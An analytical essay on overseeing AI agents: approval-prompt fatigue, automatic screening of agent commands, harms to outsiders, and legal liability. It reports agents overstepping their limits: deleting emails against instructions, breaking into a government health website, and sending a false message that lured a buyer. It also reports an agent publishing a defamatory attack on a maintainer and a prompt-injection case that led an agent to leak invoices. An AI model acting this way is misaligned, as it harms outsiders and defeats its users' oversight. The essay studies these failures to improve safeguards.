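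People do much better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and across 409,000 decisions the average player caught two in three of them. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that overstepped the task, for example by opening a file of passwords. They also blocked a routine command for clearing out old files 45% of the time.

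Knowing about the risks in general doesn't seem to be enough to make people review each action closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, and 43% among those who reported none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

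### One harmful request every 12 days

Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and the user spends 10 seconds on each request. The user spends nearly seven minutes a day on approvals. If 1 request in 500 is harmful, the user sees a harmful one about every 12 days.

A user who catches 13.6% of harmful requests will stop one roughly every three months, after about ten hours of answering prompts. At the 5% rate that Anthropic found late in a session, stopping one would take 250 working days, including 28 hours of answering prompts. That effort is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise have deleted a company's database, but not if it would have ordered the wrong shoes.

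Users are also discouraged from paying attention to approval prompts because reading them feels like a waste of time, and nearly always is. Someone who approves everything without reading is right 499 times out of 500, and the one mistake may not come to light for weeks.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly attention can fade. The researchers asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. An automatic check caught some of the faults, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 it didn't catch. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

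Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But a user who gets a harmful request every 12 days will see hundreds of good ones between harmful ones.

Many people respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips approval altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let actions through automatically.

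*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that "always allow" was the most common way products reduced approval prompts. The paper describes this option as the worst for long-term security, because every click adds to what the agent may do without asking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Software that predicts users' permission decisions, as Wu, Yang and colleagues propose, may therefore learn to approve everything if it learns from tired users.

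### Showing what an action will do

Even an attentive user can approve something harmful if the approval request leaves out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

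The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
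| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the further gain from stating the combined effect is less certain, because the plausible range for the adjusted difference is from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. With each of the two fullest prompts, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers who see a harmful request every other time are likely to be more suspicious than someone who sees one every 12 days.

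A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, a participant was ordering a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their overall accuracy. It also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

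### The effort of saying no

People are often reluctant to overrule a machine even when they have the information to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had made the error.

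Neither experiment involved an agent asking for permission, but refusing an agent usually takes extra effort too. The user has to explain what was wrong, suggest another way, or do the task by hand. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people reject a single action without ruling out the whole approach.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided them by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping can prevent a bad subscription, but it also leaves the user's task unfinished.

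### Summer Yue's inbox

The case Lambert mentioned happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". But according to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on and shut it down there. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it runs commands to delete everything older than a certain date, except messages on a list to keep.

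Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that Yue blamed a process called compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the recent messages. Yue said her large inbox had triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. The explanation is plausible, but CoClaw, a website about the agent, points out that OpenClaw's documentation doesn't independently confirm it.

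The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If Yue is right about the cause, the test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, in which case her testing showed little about how the agent would behave in a full inbox.

Her instruction was a sentence in a conversation, so it could work only while it remained in the model's context and the model gave it enough weight. An enforced permission is a check in separate software, which receives the agent's command to delete an email and doesn't pass it on until the user approves. Compaction can't remove that check because it isn't part of the conversation. Similarly, a message saying "stop" is more text for the model to interpret, whereas cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox works whatever the model does.

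Enforcement also has to cover the exact action the user approved. If an agent can swap the attachment after the user says yes, the approval doesn't give the user control over what is sent. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a system that ties each approval to a particular tool, file and recipient, and checks again if any of them changes.

### Fewer prompts, and better ones

A defender of approval prompts could accept nearly all of this and blame how products use them. People took 33 to 39 seconds to answer the most detailed prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. At 33 seconds each, answering 40 a day would take 22 minutes, which few people would tolerate, but answering five would take less than three minutes.

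Deciding which five is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's classification by reversibility, for example, stopped for approval about as often as a much simpler rule. Another option is to ask about the plan before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but people's ability to stop such actions once they could see them did not improve as much.

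Checkpoints during a task are a compromise between approving a plan and approving every step. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." According to Salerno and colleagues, 48 people in that research preferred checkpoints along the way to a single one at the end. That preference is useful for designing a product people will tolerate, but it doesn't show that checkpoints prevent more harm. In *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri proposes a more demanding prompt that requires users to write down what they expect the agent to do before they can approve it. The abstract describes a way to test the idea but gives no results.

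Users could also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software and who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the seven, taking about eight seconds per prompt. Those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked only 40%.

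The rules failed mainly because people used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Everyone who was asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome that call. Letting the agent read private messages, as 17 of 23 people did, is harder to explain.

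### Letting software do the checking

Automatic screening is the best-tested alternative. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reviews those. If the system blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method, and after three blocks in a row the user has to step in.

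Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six commands that auto mode had allowed. Auto mode did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model had flagged the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

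Hossain and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different system. When the system blocked suspicious actions outright, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacks, compared with 52 without it. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 104 to 100.

Screening could also make the remaining prompts worth reading. In the earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If a system with those error rates screened the 40 daily requests and asked the user only about the ones it flagged, the user would get a prompt every four or five days, and about three in ten prompts would involve a harmful action. In the browser game, where threats made up a similar share, players caught two thirds of them.

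Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. In a third group, a model passed ten of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested, and people still blocked only 54% of them. If users approved a third of the harmful actions that screening caught, screening and user approval together would stop about 55% of all harmful actions, compared with 83% if the software blocked every one it caught. Anthropic's auto mode refuses some actions outright, including sending secrets outside the company, and users who want to go ahead have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

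### Interruptions, caps and delays

Some users prefer to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, as Anthropic's experienced programmers did. This works only if the user can see the problem. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily spotted visible failures but missed most hidden ones. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while the agent worked and put more effort into steering it beforehand and reviewing the results. Yue was watching and knew at once that something was wrong, but had no quick way to stop the agent.

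A spending cap that the bank enforces works even if nobody is watching the agent. But the average purchase through Muse is more than $200, so a cap of $50 a day would block much of what people want the agent to do. A cap of $500 a day would allow more of those purchases, but it would also let the agent make two mistaken purchases of average size each day.

Delayed sending gives the user time to cancel a mistaken message. It could also let them review a day's messages together, which might take less effort than 40 separate interruptions. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's included a cap or a delay, so we can't tell from them how many mistakes either would prevent. Holding messages until the evening could also make urgent ones useless, such as a message telling a restaurant that the user will be 20 minutes late.

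## Harm to people who never agreed to deal with an agent

Approval prompts, spending caps and delayed sending give the user, but not the people who receive the agent's messages, a chance to stop it. A user can accept a risk to their own money or inbox, but they can't accept one on behalf of a landlord or a friend.

Those people can't easily opt out, either. Someone who distrusts Muse can decline to install it, but that won't stop other people's agents from writing to them. They may not know that an agent is writing, since it often uses its user's account. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey, found that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI.

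### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. An agent can create one even when it does exactly what its user wants.

Suppose a woman looking for a flat finds 100 adverts. An enquiry about the most promising flat is worth ten minutes of her time, one about the least promising is worth almost nothing, and the others are spread evenly in between. Her agent writes to all 100 landlords without using any of her time, and each landlord spends three minutes reading and answering. In total, the enquiries are worth 500 minutes of her time and take up 300 minutes of the landlords' time.

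The agent has done more good than harm overall, but it has written too many enquiries. About 30 of them were worth less than three minutes each to its user. Together they were worth 45 minutes to her and took 90 minutes of the landlords' time. She has no reason to hold them back, because she doesn't lose that time.

If she had written the enquiries herself, at five minutes each, she would have bothered with only the best 50. The effort would have been a nuisance to her, but it would have spared the landlords a lot of pointless mail.

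Landlords who advertise a flat invite enquiries, but most did so when each enquiry took somebody a few minutes to write. They may not want to extend that invitation to software that can write to every landlord in the city. An agent that makes a mistake can also do much more harm than wasting a few minutes of someone's time.

### A stranger at Matt Robb's door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Muse deal with the buyers. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price with one buyer, gave him Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer arrived late at night. Robb wasn't there to meet him, but Muse messaged the buyer from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!"

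*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb learned about the visit only afterwards, from Muse. He then told it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

The buyer lost an evening because he believed a false message. Robb could have compensated him for that with an apology and a lower price on the keyboard, but he could do nothing about the buyer now knowing the address. Robb was fairly lucky with his buyer, and the two eventually made amends.

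David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission.

It is still unclear what Robb had allowed Muse to do. TechSpot reported that Muse gave out the address without permission, but Sood points out that Robb's screenshots don't show whether it had permission. Muse may have gone beyond its permissions, or Robb may have granted a broad permission without realising that it covered his address. Sataua reports that Meta talked to Robb about what went wrong, but doesn't say what Meta concluded.

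The answer matters a great deal to Robb but hardly at all to the buyer, who would still have waited outside for someone who wasn't there even if Robb had granted every permission Muse needed. Singleton defended Muse by saying that it asks its users for permission, but nobody had asked the buyer for permission.

### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Permission from the user protects other people only if the user cares what happens to them. Scott Shambaugh had to deal with an agent whose operator gave it very little attention.

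Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting tool that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review code that strangers submit, and coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. Like the landlords, the maintainers were spending time on submissions that took almost no effort to send. They had therefore required each contribution to involve a person who understood the code.

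In February 2026, Shambaugh rejected a contribution from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an OpenClaw agent. The agent searched for information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name, according to his article *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The post accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact.

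The contribution was a small speed improvement that the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh explains that they set such tasks aside so that new programmers can learn, and that he had spent longer describing this one than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post and not his. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the story and admitted the error.

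Shambaugh was unusually well prepared for the attack. He had already recognised the account as an agent and removed his personal information from data brokers' websites, and he published a rebuttal within a day or so. The agent also posted an apology, but its attack stayed online. Someone who didn't write software as a hobby might not have known what had happened to them or how to respond.

### What anyone knows about the operator

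Several days later, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator. According to Shambaugh's follow-up on The Shamblog, the operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and had told it to keep a blog about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the reaction, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running for six days without explaining why.

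The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also contained a crudely worded rule against being unpleasant, which the agent evidently didn't follow.

Most of this rests on the word of an anonymous person, though some evidence supports it. The personality file largely matches one the agent itself had posted, and The Shamblog's analysis shows the account active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. Such continuous activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent it an instruction in the eight hours before the attack.

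Nobody is likely to find out for certain whether the agent acted on its own, because the operator deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are sensible guesses, but Shambaugh was the target of the attack and may not be impartial.

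The operator reported usually replying "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent passed on a comment about its work. An approval prompt would therefore have done little to protect Shambaugh, because it would have gone to someone who had already declined to supervise the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* shows that the operator's apology began with "if" and was for any personal harm the experiment might have caused.

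Robb could at least complain to Meta, but Shambaugh had no company to turn to. This was because the agent ran on free software and switched between models from several providers, none of which could see everything it was doing.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government had even less to do with the agent that broke into one of its websites in June 2026. The agent was an internal research model that OpenAI was still training and evaluating, not anyone's assistant, and it lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

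OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with national health insurance statistics. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

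Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September. So OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and another four to tell the agency.

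The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff found it about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable".

OpenAI apologised a few days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company had held off telling the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. This is understandable, but for those four weeks OpenAI knew about a weakness in Services Australia's website that the agency didn't, and anyone else could have found it in the meantime.

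Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. When asked why the company had written to a security inbox rather than to officials, Kwon said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

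A representative of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". According to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic revealed in July that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named.

The Medicare case is poor evidence of how a shopping agent will behave, because Muse and Dots have safeguards that the model in that case lacked. It matters to the debate because, as in the Hugging Face break-in, a model that had not been released to the public harmed an outsider.

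The case also shows how much outsiders depend on the developer to discover a problem and admit it. OpenAI fully controlled this agent and its records but still took weeks to notice. The company has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages instead. This is sensible for research but wouldn't work for a dot, which needs the live website to book a table or return a pair of shoes.

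### May a shop turn an agent away?

Some outsiders are big enough to refuse to deal with an agent. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its website over concerns about security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon had first asked Meta to withdraw Muse from the site, but Meta declined, MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

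There is a good case for letting Amazon do this. It owns the website and has to deal with the returns and disputes when an agent buys the wrong thing. If an agent passes itself off as a customer, Amazon will also find it harder to tell honest purchases from those made with stolen accounts.

Users have a good case too. The account and the money are theirs, and people have long sent others to shop for them. Shops don't normally ask whether a customer is buying for a neighbour. Someone who can't see a screen or use a mouse may also need an agent far more than the average Muse user does.

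Amazon's case is much stronger against agents that hide what they are than against agents in general. If Meta made Muse identify itself and Amazon still refused to serve it, the security argument would be weaker and a commercial motive would be harder to rule out. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistants, and Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon has already sued Perplexity, another AI company, over its shopping agent.

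A small shop would lose sales by turning agents away, so it has reason to do so only if they cause trouble. Amazon can refuse a rival's agent for worse reasons, because many customers will come back and shop there themselves.

Most people can't do what Amazon did. A buyer on Marketplace can't easily block agents' messages that come from ordinary people's accounts. Matplotlib did have a rule about contributions from agents, and Shambaugh became a target because he enforced it.

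### Labels and names

The Shamblog calls for rules that would require agents to identify themselves as AI and be traceable to their owners. Operators would be liable for what their agents do, and platforms would have to enforce the rules. The cases of Robb's buyer and Shambaugh show why an agent may need both a label and a traceable owner, since the two solve different problems.

A label would probably have helped Robb's buyer. If the messages had come from "Muse, acting for Matt Robb", he could have asked to hear from Robb himself before setting out at night. OpenAI's plan to give its agents their own email addresses would provide something similar. But a label wouldn't have kept Robb's address private, and it wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, who already knew he was dealing with an agent and needed to know whose it was.

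Software can make such labels hard to fake. A developer uses a secret key to add a digital signature to every request its agent sends, and publishes a matching key that any website can use to check the signature. Amazon could then be sure that a request came from Meta's agent. If something went wrong, Amazon could complain to Meta, which would know who the agent was acting for. The user wouldn't have to give their name to every website the agent visited.

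This would work quite well for Muse and Dots, which run on their developers' computers. An agent like MJ Rathbun has no company to sign its requests, and somebody who wanted to harass people would leave the signature off. Websites can't refuse every unsigned request, because people browsing for themselves don't sign theirs either. GitHub, the site where MJ Rathbun offered its code, could ask anyone who opens an account for an agent to prove who they are, and keep the name private unless there is a serious complaint. That would make ordinary carelessness easier to trace, but it would also put some burden on people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

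Developers also need a reason to have their agents identify themselves. If Amazon blocks every agent that does, a developer who wants an agent to shop there will do better by disguising it. A shop that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to admit at least some of those that do.

### Three cases and no denominator

Nobody knows how typical these incidents are. Calculating a rate requires counting the times an agent did the same sort of thing without trouble, and there is no public count of the Marketplace sales that Muse has handled. One pickup like Robb's would be alarming if Muse had arranged 1,000 by late September, but if it had arranged a million, its record might well be better than that of human sellers, who also give out wrong times and fail to turn up. Singleton mentioned reports similar to Robb's but didn't say how many there were.

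OpenAI's review comes closest to supplying a denominator, since Information Age reports that it covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Even ten break-ins in two billion runs would be a rate of 1 in 200 million. But many of those runs may have had no internet access, so far fewer may have been able to end in a break-in. The review could also count only the incidents it recognised.

News coverage distorts how common these harms seem, in both directions. Reporters don't write about the pickups that go smoothly, but they also miss harms that nobody publicizes. People heard about these cases because Robb has a large online audience, Shambaugh has a blog and the patience to analyse an agent's activity, and Albanese is a prime minister. If Robb's buyer had gone home without complaining, he would probably have concluded that the seller was rude, and nobody would have counted his case.

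A developer could learn more by asking the people its agent has contacted. Meta, for example, could ask a random sample of people who have received messages from Muse whether any were false or unwelcome. If the people who replied were typical, a few thousand replies without a complaint would show that such messages were rare. The survey would be cheap, but Meta would first have to tell some recipients that they had been dealing with an agent.

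## Who pays when an agent causes harm

People who oppose approval before release can propose protecting strangers another way, by letting companies release what they like but making them pay for the damage. This leaves the decision to the company, which knows far more about its agent than an official does. The threat of having to pay also covers failures that nobody thought to test for, and it works even when nobody knows the failure rate, because the company takes on that uncertainty. But the threat is weaker when injured people are less likely to get any money.

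Four main areas of law determine who pays when an agent causes harm. Contract law determines whether a deal the agent made binds its user. Negligence law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Product liability law can make the maker of a defective product pay even if the maker was careful. Consumer protection law gives buyers some rights regardless of what they agreed to.

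### The wrong shoes

If an agent orders a $200 pair of shoes in the wrong size and the shop won't take them back, does the user have to pay for something they never chose?

In the United States, people probably have to pay for what their agents buy. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program that acts at least partly without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody looked at the terms. The Act treats the program as a tool, so a business whose computer automatically reorders stock has placed the order itself, and a person whose agent buys shoes has bought them.

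The Future of Privacy Forum says the Act also lets people escape a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake, and that companies can't remove this right by contract. The Act's wording is narrower, covering only an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page. The buyer must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

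In the shoe example, the buyer's own agent made the error, and most shops show a summary of the order before payment. A court might read the rule broadly to help the buyer. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and it seldom helps a buyer whose mistake the shop could not have noticed.

Companies use confirmation prompts partly to give buyers a chance to correct errors, which makes it harder for buyers to cancel a purchase later. Most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a prompt can fail as a safety check and still leave the user responsible for the result.

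Consumer protection law is more useful in Europe. Buyers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days for any reason, and often pay only the return postage. The United States has no general equivalent. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a bank could reasonably argue that someone who gave an agent a card to shop with had authorised it to spend.

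The user could try to recover the $200 from the developer instead. A human assistant who ignored clear instructions might have to cover the loss, but an agent has no money, and developers' terms of service limit what they owe. In 2025, OpenAI's general terms for individuals capped its liability at what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. Facebook's general terms had a similar cap, while Anthropic's consumer terms counted only six months of payments.

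Under terms like these, someone who had paid for ChatGPT Plus for a year could recover at most $240, and someone using a free agent could recover at most $100, less than half of the average purchase through Muse. Both would still have to show that the company had done something wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users, but few people would go to court over $200.

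### Who is visiting the shop?

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity has produced the most important US ruling so far on shopping agents. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep it off the site, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A district court in California temporarily barred the assistant in March 2026.

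The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser, running on the user's own computer, contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool, however advanced. The court also worried that ruling for Amazon could expose shoppers to criminal liability.

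On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

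The decision was a clear win for Perplexity, but it has a downside for users. If the user is the one visiting Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking Amazon's rules. Amazon told people shopping with Muse that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is unlikely to sue its own customers over a purchase, but it could close their accounts.

Developers also face legal risk. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling leaves websites free to enforce their terms of service, and describes an earlier case in which hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages, sued LinkedIn. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

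The August ruling may not protect Meta or OpenAI. Muse and Dots run in the cloud, so the machine that contacts the shop isn't the user's. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections of this kind. That is sensible legal advice, but where an agent runs has little effect on how likely it is to order the wrong thing.

### The disclosed address

Suppose an agent gives a stranger the address of a flat that its user shares with a friend who has never used an agent.

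To win a negligence claim, the friend would generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused a kind of harm for which courts award money. If nothing else happens, the claim will often fail in the United States because the friend has no loss that a court can easily measure. If the stranger comes back and injures the friend, the loss is obvious, but the developer will argue that the stranger caused it.

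The developer might also blame the agent. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

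*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims tribunal decision and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a business that used a chatbot, not the company that developed the underlying software. By the same reasoning, if Muse sent a buyer a false message about a Marketplace pickup, the message could count as the user's own statement, and the buyer's claim would be against the user.

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault.

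This is a modest change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which the defence had worked, and noted that the injured person must still prove every part of the claim. The harder problem is foreseeability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that AI systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply legal ideas that depend on foresight and blame. A developer barred from arguing that the agent acted alone can still argue that nobody could have expected what it did.

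A developer would have a weak argument that a mistake was unforeseeable if it had already seen its agent make that mistake. In OpenAI's tests, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, so the company could hardly call a misdirected message unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to publish fewer test results, which would make it harder for everyone else to judge the risk.

The $100 cap in the developer's terms applies to the user but not to the friend, who never agreed to those terms. But the user and the developer have the records of what the agent did, and the friend may have to sue to see them. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces a paper about disputes over agents, including those in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority.

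### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon give injured people a better claim against manufacturers. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without requiring proof of carelessness. Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

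OpenAI extended Dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the rules take effect, so the original release probably falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Courts may have to decide whether a later change, such as a much more capable model, amounts to a new product.

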